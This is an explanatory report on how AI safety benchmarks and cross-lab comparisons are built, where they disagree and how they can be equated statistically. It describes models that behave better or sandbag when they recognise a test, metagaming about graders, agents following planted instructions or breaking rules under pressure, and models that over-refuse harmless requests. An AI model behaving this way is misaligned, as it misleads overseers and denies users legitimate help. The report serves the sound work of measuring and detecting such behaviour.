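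Neither company's models did best on every test. OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at putting the operator's instructions above the user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Which is better depends on how a tester weighs a refusal against a false answer. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than the Claude models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Both companies reported some results that favoured their rival, which makes deliberate bias less likely.

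Unintended bias is harder to rule out. Each company knew its own models much better than its competitor's and had different access to them, and OpenAI said it was not aiming for an exact like-for-like comparison. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model so that the tests could run, so the results are useful for finding weaknesses in the models but are a poor guide to which product was safer.

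In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models from China with US models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It covered 19 benchmarks of ability, cost, security and political content. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

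The US Commerce Secretary used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, replied that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national security threat, and pointed out that the agency had reported no hidden malicious code and no theft of users' data. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on its own servers, while the closed US models came with whatever protections their developers had built into the service, so some of the gap may be due to those protections rather than the models themselves.

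The best defence of CAISI's method is that many companies use open-weight models the way CAISI tested them. A firm that builds an agent on downloaded weights gets no filter unless it adds one, so it needs to know how the bare model performs. A comparison with only open-weight US models would be more useful to that firm, and CAISI did include one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The findings are less informative about DeepSeek's own hosted service, and they don't show how safe Chinese models are in general. The question still matters because China has embraced open-weight models, and researchers say this is closing its capability gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

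### Whether the units agree

Some testers measure how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported a comparison of two unnamed models released six months apart. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. Unlike FAR.AI's figures, this measure accounts for attackers who adapt, but each test takes up the time of the few people with the necessary skills.

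Every unit can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with a system's safeguards.

| Unit | Used by | Can change when |
|---|---|---|
| Grade relative to a reference | MLCommons | The reference systems improve |
| Dollars per universal jailbreak | FAR.AI | The developer changes its prices |
| Break rate per attempt | Gray Swan | The attackers become more skilled |
| Expert time | UK AI Security Institute | The experts learn from earlier tests |

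Prices can even reverse a ranking. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts against system A and 2% against system B, but each attempt costs $2 on A and $10 on B because B's developer charges more. One success then costs $200 on average against A and $500 against B, so B looks better defended when measured in dollars, even though attacks on it succeed twice as often.

Converting hours into dollars can also make a comparison misleading. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. But FAR.AI counts only the price of using the model and assumes that the attacker already has its software, so the two figures cover different kinds of spending.

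Few systems appear in more than one of these tests, so it is hard to say whether the different measures rank systems the same way. When the same systems do appear, their order is often the same but the gaps between them differ. On FORTRESS, Scale AI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon have almost equal risk scores of 13.4 and 14.2, so a buyer who saw only those scores might treat the two as interchangeable. Astra also does better in Gray Swan's test, but there Neon's safeguards break four times as often as Astra's on chemical requests and twice as often on biological ones.

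Comparisons of developers' earlier models gave similar results. FORTRESS gave o1 a much lower risk score than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro but not GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models have thus done better than Google's in three tests of resistance to misuse, which used different items and units. FORTRESS's results for DeepSeek also match CAISI's, since DeepSeek-R1 had a much higher risk score than o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these tests measure whether a system helps someone who wants to do harm, so their agreement is weak evidence about other properties. In the 2025 exchange, the order of the OpenAI and Anthropic models changed from one property to the next.

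## Experiments that change the test and keep the models fixed

When two tests such as FORTRESS and Gray Swan's tracker rank the same systems differently, it is unclear whether the prompts, the judges or the attackers are responsible. Researchers can find out by keeping the models fixed and changing one part of the test at a time. If the ranking changes, it depends partly on that part of the test. If the ranking stays the same, that part probably matters little for ranking those models, although it may matter for others.

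### Five prompt sets and five scorers

A crossed design pairs every option for one part of a test with every option for another. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split each of five public benchmarks into a prompt set and a scorer, then ran all 25 combinations. They tested 13 open-weight models: four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" models, whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed, and six models that developers had trained further, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer, so any difference between two scorers' results on one prompt set comes from the scorers.

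The scorers for the five benchmarks use quite different criteria for "unsafe", even though all five benchmarks take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers.

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate on its own prompts | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | A response that raises an ethical concern | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that breaks a provider's policy, graded from 1 to 5 | average grade 2.5 | 0.29 |
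| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer counted almost every forbidden question as answered, while JailbreakBench's scorer detected specific harmful details in only 12% of the same responses. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave rates near 100% on the other prompt sets, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left that scorer out of their comparisons between models.

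The table also shows that there is no simple conversion between prompt sets, because which set is harder depends on the scorer. Switching to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts lowers the rate from 0.57 to 0.35 under HarmEval's scorer but raises it from 0.21 to 0.45 under StrongREJECT's.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much each model's unsafe rate varied when they changed only the scorer or only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when they swapped scorers and 0.099 when they swapped prompts. Scorers made the larger difference for only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive. It is much clearer that both matter, because shifts of 10 or 15 percentage points are larger than many of the gaps companies advertise.

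Some scorers gave steadier rates across prompt sets than others. The standard deviation was 0.056 for JailbreakBench's scorer and 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute JailbreakBench's steadiness to its strict threshold. Part of it may arise because a scorer that flags few responses has less room to vary. Scorers disagreed most about responses to HarmEval's prompts, which its makers had chosen partly for toxic wording. They disagreed least about responses to the StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench prompts, whose makers had looked for requests with specific, recognisable answers.

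The way a developer picks test items can also favour particular models. For the tests in its GPT-5.6 safety report, OpenAI chose conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding ideally. This is a sensible way to measure a developer's own progress, but it would put OpenAI's older models at a disadvantage in a comparison with a rival's model, because the items were chosen only from the older models' failures.

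### Stable extremes and an unstable middle

Changing the scorer matters little to a buyer if every model's rate moves by the same amount, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tracked the models' ranking. Gemma-2 was among the three safest models in every combination. Two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe.

The middle of the ranking moved much more. One finance model covered nine of the 13 positions, depending on the combination, and a medical model and another finance model covered six each. Some of this movement is inevitable, because a middle-ranked model can move either way while the safest can only fall, and models with similar unsafe rates change places after a small shift. The result still matters because buyers usually choose between models that are fairly close together, and rarely between a cautious model and one stripped of its refusals.

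All 13 models are open-weight, and the four chat models that Khan and Hadfield-Menell started from have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The experiment therefore does not show how much the ranking of the leading commercial systems would change.

### Do two tests of privacy measure the same thing?

Many safety reports make claims about one kind of harm, such as fraud or breaches of privacy. If two benchmarks both measure how well models protect privacy, they should rank models in a similar order. But similar rankings are only weak evidence that both benchmarks measure privacy, because some models comply with almost any request and would rank low whatever kind of harm a benchmark measured.

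The psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a stricter check in 1959, which they called the multitrait-multimethod approach. Applied to safety tests, each category of harm is a trait and each benchmark is a method. The analyst calculates two average rank correlations for a category such as privacy:

- The convergent correlation compares rankings on privacy from different benchmarks.
- The discriminant correlation compares the privacy ranking with rankings on other harms within the same benchmark.

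The category passes if the convergent correlation is higher. If it is lower, a model's position depends more on the benchmark than on the harm the benchmark is supposed to measure.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
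| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four categories pass, but with only 13 models, margins of 0.03 or less are too small to distinguish a pass from a fail. The first six rows are better read together. Benchmarks agree well on concrete harms, and models that comply with one kind of harmful request tend to comply with the others. Benchmarks agree less in the last three rows. For example, a model that ranks well for privacy on one benchmark may rank badly on another.

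Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the responses on which scorers disagreed most. Many were in a grey area between discussion and help. For example, a model asked how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information might explain the danger in general terms. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. Models also often refuse a political question and then explain the issue, and broad ethical rubrics may flag such responses. Some of the disagreement may instead arise because the researchers matched categories by name, so two sets of "privacy" prompts may cover different things. In either case, if a company cites one benchmark to show that its model respects privacy, another benchmark might well contradict that claim.

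### Agent benchmarks and Kendall's W

Agent tests leave even more to the designer, who has to choose the tools, the simulated workplace and the definition of a harmful action. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and reports results for 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether agents follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. ODCV-Bench measures how often agents under pressure to hit a target break rules to do so.

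Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. For each model, the analyst adds up its ranks on all the benchmarks. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they disagree, the totals bunch together. With m benchmarks and n models,

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the models' totals and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when all the totals are equal.

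Unrelated rankings do not give a W of 0, though. When there are no ties, W depends on r, the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings:

W = (1 + (m − 1) × r) / m

Four unrelated rankings have, on average, a correlation r of zero and a W of 0.25. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10, which corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2. Unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time.

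The calculation covers 11 of the 12 models, because one could not finish AgentHarm. Ten of those 11 scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them. If tied models share an average rank and the formula corrects for ties, the published scores give a W of about 0.20, which is closer to what chance would produce and still shows no agreement. But with so few models, W would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed modest agreement.

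Small samples of tasks also contribute to the disagreement between rankings. Each model attempted 50 AgentHarm tasks, and the safest few differ by a single task. If Li and colleagues reran AgentHarm with new tasks, the order of those models would probably change. But chance cannot explain the largest reversals. The table gives unsafe rates with 95% intervals.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
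|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 (0.60–0.84) | 0.40 (0.34–0.46) | 0.67 (0.56–0.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 (0.02–0.16) | 1.00 (0.98–1.00) | 0.12 (0.06–0.20) |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Claude was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for least safe on AgentDojo. These benchmarks test different risks, so a model can really handle one well and another badly.

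That explanation does not work for AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test planted instructions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% to capable agents that follow every instruction they read, including planted ones. They point out that four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces rank the models similarly. But the workplaces share a scoring method, so a flaw in that method would affect all of them. Campbell and Fiske would count this as agreement within one method, which is weaker evidence than agreement between different methods.

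### Seven models or eighteen

A set of models can also be too small to show how two benchmarks are related. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using each benchmark's official code. In one of them, R-Judge, the model reads records of other agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Across the first seven models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of −0.64 with its safety on AgentHarm, so models that raised fewer false alarms seemed more willing to do harm. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

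For two unrelated rankings of n models, Spearman's correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models. Unrelated rankings of seven models give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.64 about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, about the same share as unrelated rankings would give.

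Eighteen models is still a small sample. The standard deviation only falls to 0.24, and leaving out one company's models gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on which company was left out. The larger sample no longer shows evidence of a trade-off, but it does not prove that the two scores are unrelated.

A shortage of test items is less likely to explain the disagreement between benchmarks here than in the study by Li and colleagues. When Wang and colleagues resampled the items in R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, the new rankings had average correlations of at least 0.97 with the originals. Each benchmark therefore ranks these models consistently, but the rankings differ between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but judged only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records to be safe, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful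 task an agent completes, so a weak agent that tries and fails looks safe.

Two tests of the same behaviour agreed much more closely. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a test that combined StrongREJECT's forbidden prompts with three known jailbreaks. After an adjustment for general ability, the correlation across 19 models was +0.72, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with a harmful request, although AgentHarm uses multi-step tasks with tools and the jailbreak test uses single messages. Both rely on judges from OpenAI, but a Gemini judge ranked the models almost identically on the jailbreak test.

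Even the formula that turns verdicts into a score can change a ranking. R-Judge's official score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that really are unsafe) and the hit rate. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that flags every record has a precision of π and a hit rate of 1, so its score is

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, a model that flags every record would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, even though they did distinguish between unsafe and harmless records. The model that flags everything would score only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe records and the share of harmless records that a model classifies correctly.

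### Safety scores and general ability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary capability gain as a safety gain, which the researchers called "safetywashing". If a benchmark has this correlation, its safety ranking mostly repeats the capability ranking, and a buyer learns little new from it.

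Wang and colleagues measured capability by combining scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge. They then compared this measure with three outcomes from outside the four agent benchmarks, and later added newer models for two of those outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation with capability, 2024–25 models | With newer models added |
|---|---|---|
| Completing multi-step retail tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
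| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |

More capable models clearly did better at ordinary tasks, but the relation between capability and safety depended on the outcome measured and the models included. The intervals for blackmail and leaks include zero in both columns. The interval for jailbreaks in the larger group, 0.03 to 0.60, barely excludes zero.

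The R-Judge results are closer to the pattern that Ren and colleagues described. Balanced accuracy correlated with MMLU at +0.71, perhaps because spotting danger in a long record depends partly on reading well. The share of harmless records that a model cleared correlated with MMLU at only +0.16. That correlation was +0.85 for the first nine models, so reporting the results at that point would have meant claiming a strong link that later disappeared.

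Three models with nearly equal scores on the knowledge tests also behaved very differently, with o3-mini avoiding blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, Grok 4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%. The worry about safetywashing therefore seems justified for tests of whether a model can recognise danger, but less so for tests of what it is willing to do. However, MMLU and GPQA do not measure skill with tools, so a better measure of agents' ability might correlate more closely with their safety.

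A buyer or auditor can check a benchmark for this problem by ranking the same models on a capability test. If the two rankings are nearly identical, the safety score adds little to the capability score. The buyer or auditor still needs to find the reason for any difference, because noise in either test would also make the rankings differ.

### Different testers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell, Li and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues each ran their own experiments from start to finish. Another team might translate a prompt or set up the tools differently, or disagree about which responses are harmful. Government institutes have been working on this problem together since November 2024, when the US, UK and Singapore institutes led a pilot test of a single model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the group was then called, described the pilot as a proof of concept for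 international testing.

Later exercises used harder material. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Network's *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers tests of agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, that exercise was meant to align the participants' approaches. The exercises are therefore more useful for improving test methods than for finding out which model is safest.

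Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* identifies one reason testers disagree. Human and automated graders may reach different verdicts because opinions differ about a task and its context. If an agent copies a client's phone number into an email to a colleague, one grader may see a leak and another a normal part of the job, depending on what each assumes about the office. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's benchmarks also agreed least on privacy, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a breach.

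Two institutes that get different results can narrow down the cause by grading each other's transcripts. If they grade the same transcripts differently, at least part of the gap comes from their graders. If their grades agree but their own runs still produce different rates, the cause is more likely to be the set-up or random variation in the model's behaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

Two models can also take an identical test under different conditions if only one of them detects that it is being tested. Such detection is called evaluation awareness, and it may make a model look safer than it is. The model may behave better than it would in use, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately underperform, for example to hide a dangerous ability.

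Suppose models X and Y each respond unsafely to 10% of risky requests in real use, but to only 2% when they recognise a test. If a model recognises a share r of the test items, its measured rate is

r × 2% + (1 − r) × 10%

If X recognises 80% of the items, its unsafe rate is 3.6%. If Y recognises 10%, its rate is 9.2%. The two are equally unsafe in use, but X appears more than twice as safe. A larger test or a better judge would not remove this difference.

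Real models differ in how often they mention being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from an earlier version of GPT-5.5, Forkast reported. Apollo warned that the lower figure is not clearly an improvement. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions could understate its awareness.

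Awareness does not always change the score either. In another Apollo test, which OpenAI describes, GPT-5.5 learned that high marks might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. Its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. It still answered every question correctly on two versions of the test and scored 99.6% on a third. In the example of X and Y, this would be a model with a high r that behaves the same in tests and in use. Changing the stated stakes can therefore make a model much more aware of being tested, but there is no sign that the awareness distorted this score.

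A tester therefore cannot correct a comparison using only how often each model recognises a test. It is more useful to give each model the same items in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and compare how much each model's behaviour changes. If model X's unsafe rate rises from 3% in the test-like version to 9% in the realistic one, while model Y's is 9% in both, X's advantage came from recognising the test.

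Even the realistic version can contain clues. OpenAI calls reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the scenario "metagaming". A model can do this without deciding whether the situation is a test, for example by considering how somebody will grade its answer. Testers can look for metagaming only if they can read the model's intermediate reasoning, which OpenAI has shared with METR and Apollo since GPT-5. Comparing awareness fairly between companies would require the same access to every company's models.

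## Putting scores from different test sets on one scale

A buyer may have to choose between two systems that were given different tests and be unable to rerun either test. Examination boards face the same problem every year when they write new papers, because a candidate who sat an easy paper should not get a better grade than an equally able candidate who sat a hard one.

One solution is to repeat some questions. Suppose two years' papers share 20 questions, and candidates average 12 marks on them in both years. On the other questions, the average is 60 marks in the first year and 54 in the second. Since the two groups did equally well on the shared questions, they are probably equally able, and the other questions on the second paper are probably about six marks harder. The board can then treat 54 on the second paper as equal to 60 on the first. It can also link the papers by having one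 group of people sit both. Examiners call the shared questions or people anchors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses language models as the shared test-takers, since it is easy to have a model answer every question in a collection but rarely practical with a person.

Treating the second paper as six marks harder for everyone is crude, because a harder paper may lower weak candidates' scores more than strong candidates' scores. Item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for educational tests, instead estimates how test-takers of different ability perform on each question.

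### Trait, difficulty and discrimination

The theory explains each response with three numbers. In a test of refusing harmful requests, they are:

- θ, the system's trait, an unobserved property such as strictness in refusing;
- b, the item's difficulty, which is the level of the trait at which a system has an even chance of responding safely;
- a, the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply that chance rises as the trait increases.

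The two-parameter model, named after the two numbers that describe each item, combines them as

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a = 2, a system one unit above an item's difficulty responds safely 88% of the time, and a system one unit below does so 12% of the time. If a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a response to that item is weaker evidence of how strict a system is. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete a task as the difficulty.

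An analyst starts with a table of safe and unsafe responses, with one row per system and one column per item. A computer then searches for the system traits, item difficulties and item discriminations that make the table most likely.

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1. Assistant A responds safely to 80% of a set of easy items (difficulty −1), and assistant B responds safely to 60% of a set of hard items (difficulty +1). Rearranging the formula gives θ = b + log(P / (1 − P)).

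| | Items taken | Pass rate | Estimated trait | Expected pass rate on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | Easy | 80% | −1 + 1.39 = 0.39 | 35% |
| Assistant B | Hard | 60% | 1 + 0.41 = 1.41 | 92% |

B ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

### Why the scale needs an anchor

This result depends on knowing that the hard items are 2 units harder than the easy ones, which the analyst cannot work out from the two pass rates. If the analyst instead assumed a difficulty of 0 for both sets, A's trait would be 1.39 and B's 0.41, and A would rank above B. Both assumptions fit the data equally well because the formula uses only the difference between θ and b. Adding the same number to a system's trait and to the difficulty of every item it took leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

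Suppose a reference system takes both test sets and passes 73% of the easy items and 27% of the hard ones. Its log odds of passing are about +1 and −1. Since its trait is the same in both cases, the hard items must be about 2 units harder. Items that appear in both sets can also link the two scales.

A small anchor gives only a rough link. If the reference system took 50 items from each set, the 95% interval for the gap in difficulty would be about 1.1 to 2.9 units. B's lead over A could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9, before allowing for chance variation in A's and B's own scores.

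Relying on one shared item is riskier still. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares a hate-speech scale built from human ratings with one built from language models' ratings. The researchers aligned the scales by shifting one until a single item had the same difficulty on both. If the models had treated that item unusually, every other difficulty on the shifted scale would have been off by the same amount. A shift also cannot change the order of items, and two of them still ranked differently on the two scales.

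Anchors must also stay the same over time. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines a composite index of AI capability that kept the same name even though its publisher changed its basis at least five times. After such a change, the same models typically scored 0.56 to 0.88 times their earlier scores. The researchers used models with results from several periods to put the old and new figures on one scale. GPT-4o, for example, had results on 17 benchmarks spanning 2024 to 2026. This works only if the model behind each name does not change, so they counted updated versions as separate models.

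### Eight benchmarks, at least two traits

The two-parameter model gives each system a single trait, which makes sense only if one trait explains most of the differences between systems. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked this for safety in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by testing 192 language models on eight benchmarks containing more than 5,000 items. They estimated each model's trait on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete results, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits behind many correlated scores.

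One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, were between −0.67 and −0.77. So models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as in the biology tests described earlier. Models' truthfulness was almost unrelated to how readily they refused requests.

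A simple average of the eight scores would hide this conflict, because five of the benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests and only one tests over-refusal. If a developer made its model stricter, raising the five refusal scores by 5 points each and lowering the over-refusal score by 20, the average would still rise by about 0.6 points.

Reversing the over-refusal score before averaging makes the composite more consistent, but not a better measure of safety. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation between the three rose from −0.18 to +0.78. The resulting composite measures strictness well, so a model can improve its score by refusing harmless requests. Factor analysis can show which scores vary together, but somebody still has to decide how much an unnecessary refusal should count against a model.

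The evidence is strong for at least two traits but weaker for a third. When the researchers analysed all the items together, one standard criterion favoured two factors. They also describe the factor names as summaries, not validated traits.

Even a single benchmark may measure several traits at once. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items from Stanford's HELM Safety. A quarter of the items ask for copyrighted text, so a model's score partly reflects how its developer handles copyright. The researchers compared statistical models by their log loss on unseen responses (lower is better). The loss was 0.470 with one trait and 0.258 with separate traits for plain requests, requests set in a longer context and copyright requests. Some of the improvement may not come from the extra traits, since keeping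 one trait but giving each item a minimum pass rate reduced the loss to 0.322.

### Shorter tests

Many items in a large benchmark are far too easy or too hard for a given system to reveal much about it. Under the two-parameter model, the information from one response is

a² × P × (1 − P)

which is greatest when the system has an even chance of passing. For assistant B, with its trait of 1.41, one item of matching difficulty is worth about three of the easy items that A took. An adaptive test uses this by updating its estimate of the trait after every response and then choosing the most informative item left.

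Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated models' full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from about ten adaptively chosen items, with 18–34% less error than from ten random items. They used 97–99% fewer items than the full benchmarks, and the resulting rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92–0.94. The advantage over random selection shrank as the tests got longer. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

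The researchers also built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three traits and compared it with 25 randomly chosen items on models left out of the calibration.

| Trait | Error, selected items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, selected items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
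| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

On a score from 0 to 1, an error of 0.047 is nearly five percentage points, about the gap between the published rates of 3% and 8% in the report's first example. Tests this short are useful for frequent checks during development, but they cannot show which of two systems with close scores is safer. Randomly chosen items ranked the models almost as well for two of the three traits, which suggests that much of the reduction in length is possible because the benchmarks contain repetitive items.

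*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly large but uneven savings on six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all items, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random items did just as well as adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection had not reached it with 3,000, possibly because the researchers had only 19 models for estimating the properties of 11,435 items.

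They also found that the estimated trait separates models whose raw scores are bunched near 100%. On a set of 1,000 requests from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models had safe rates above 95%, but their traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This extra separation comes partly from the scale, because log odds stretch differences near 100%. A model with one failure in 1,000 has log odds of 6.9, and a second failure would lower them to 6.2. A large gap at the top of the scale can therefore come from very few responses.

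### Detecting extra caution during a test

The same statistics can help detect a model that behaves unusually well when it recognises a test. A person-fit check compares a system's responses with those expected from its estimated trait. A system that refuses requests most others comply with should also refuse requests that nearly every system refuses. If it refuses the first kind but complies with the second, the pattern is suspicious even if the total score looks normal.

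To test the check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. They call this sandbagging, although the models hid a willingness to comply, not an ability. They set the check to flag 10% of 171 models that had received no such instruction, then ran it on about 30 sandbagging runs of each kind.

| When the model was extra cautious | Share of runs flagged |
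|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every item | 35% |

For the two selective kinds, detection ranged from 80% to 100% depending on how the researchers worded the instruction. Caution on every item is harder to detect because it looks like the behaviour of a genuinely stricter model. Comparing each model's trait with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of each kind. However, an auditor testing a new model has no earlier estimate.

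The 10% false-alarm rate is also a serious limitation if sandbagging is rare. If 5 models in 100 were selectively cautious, the person-fit check would flag four or five of them, along with nine or ten models that were not. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of sandbagging. Models trained to evade the check could be harder to catch than models following a simple instruction.

Comparing individual responses can also reveal that a company has changed the model it offers under a given name. One online model's results differed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items from its results two months earlier, when ordinary variation would explain only about 2%. If a tester had used that model as an anchor, its changed behaviour would have looked like a change in the difficulty of the test.

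### Items that change between groups and languages

An item shows differential item functioning if test-takers with the same level of a trait have different chances of passing it depending on their group. This breaks measurement invariance for that item, which matters especially for tests in several languages.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 61 configurations of language models from five developers. Most models appeared in several configurations with different settings for randomness. To separate the possible reasons for an unsafe response, the researchers extended the two-parameter model:

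P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]))

Here δ is how much stricter a model is in a given language than in English, γ is how much harder the language is for models in general, and τ is the extra difficulty of one request in that language. A large τ indicates differential item functioning. All three are zero in English, the reference language.

Without anchors, the analysis could not tell whether a language was harder or the requests had all become harder in translation. The researchers first dropped requests that almost every model or almost no model handled safely. From the rest, they chose as anchors the 40 requests whose difficulty and discrimination changed least between English and the other languages, and kept τ close to zero for them. They acknowledge that these anchors are relatively stable rather than perfect.

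Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, contrary to the usual expectation. These included all 16 Grok configurations and all four from DeepSeek. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Many GPT models instead did worst in Swahili or Javanese, so the gap between two developers' models can depend on the test language.

Some of the largest values of τ came from translation errors. One translation changed a question about how to "hot-wire a car" into one about how to warm a car, which a model has no reason to refuse. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so correcting the worst translations would leave most of the differences in place.

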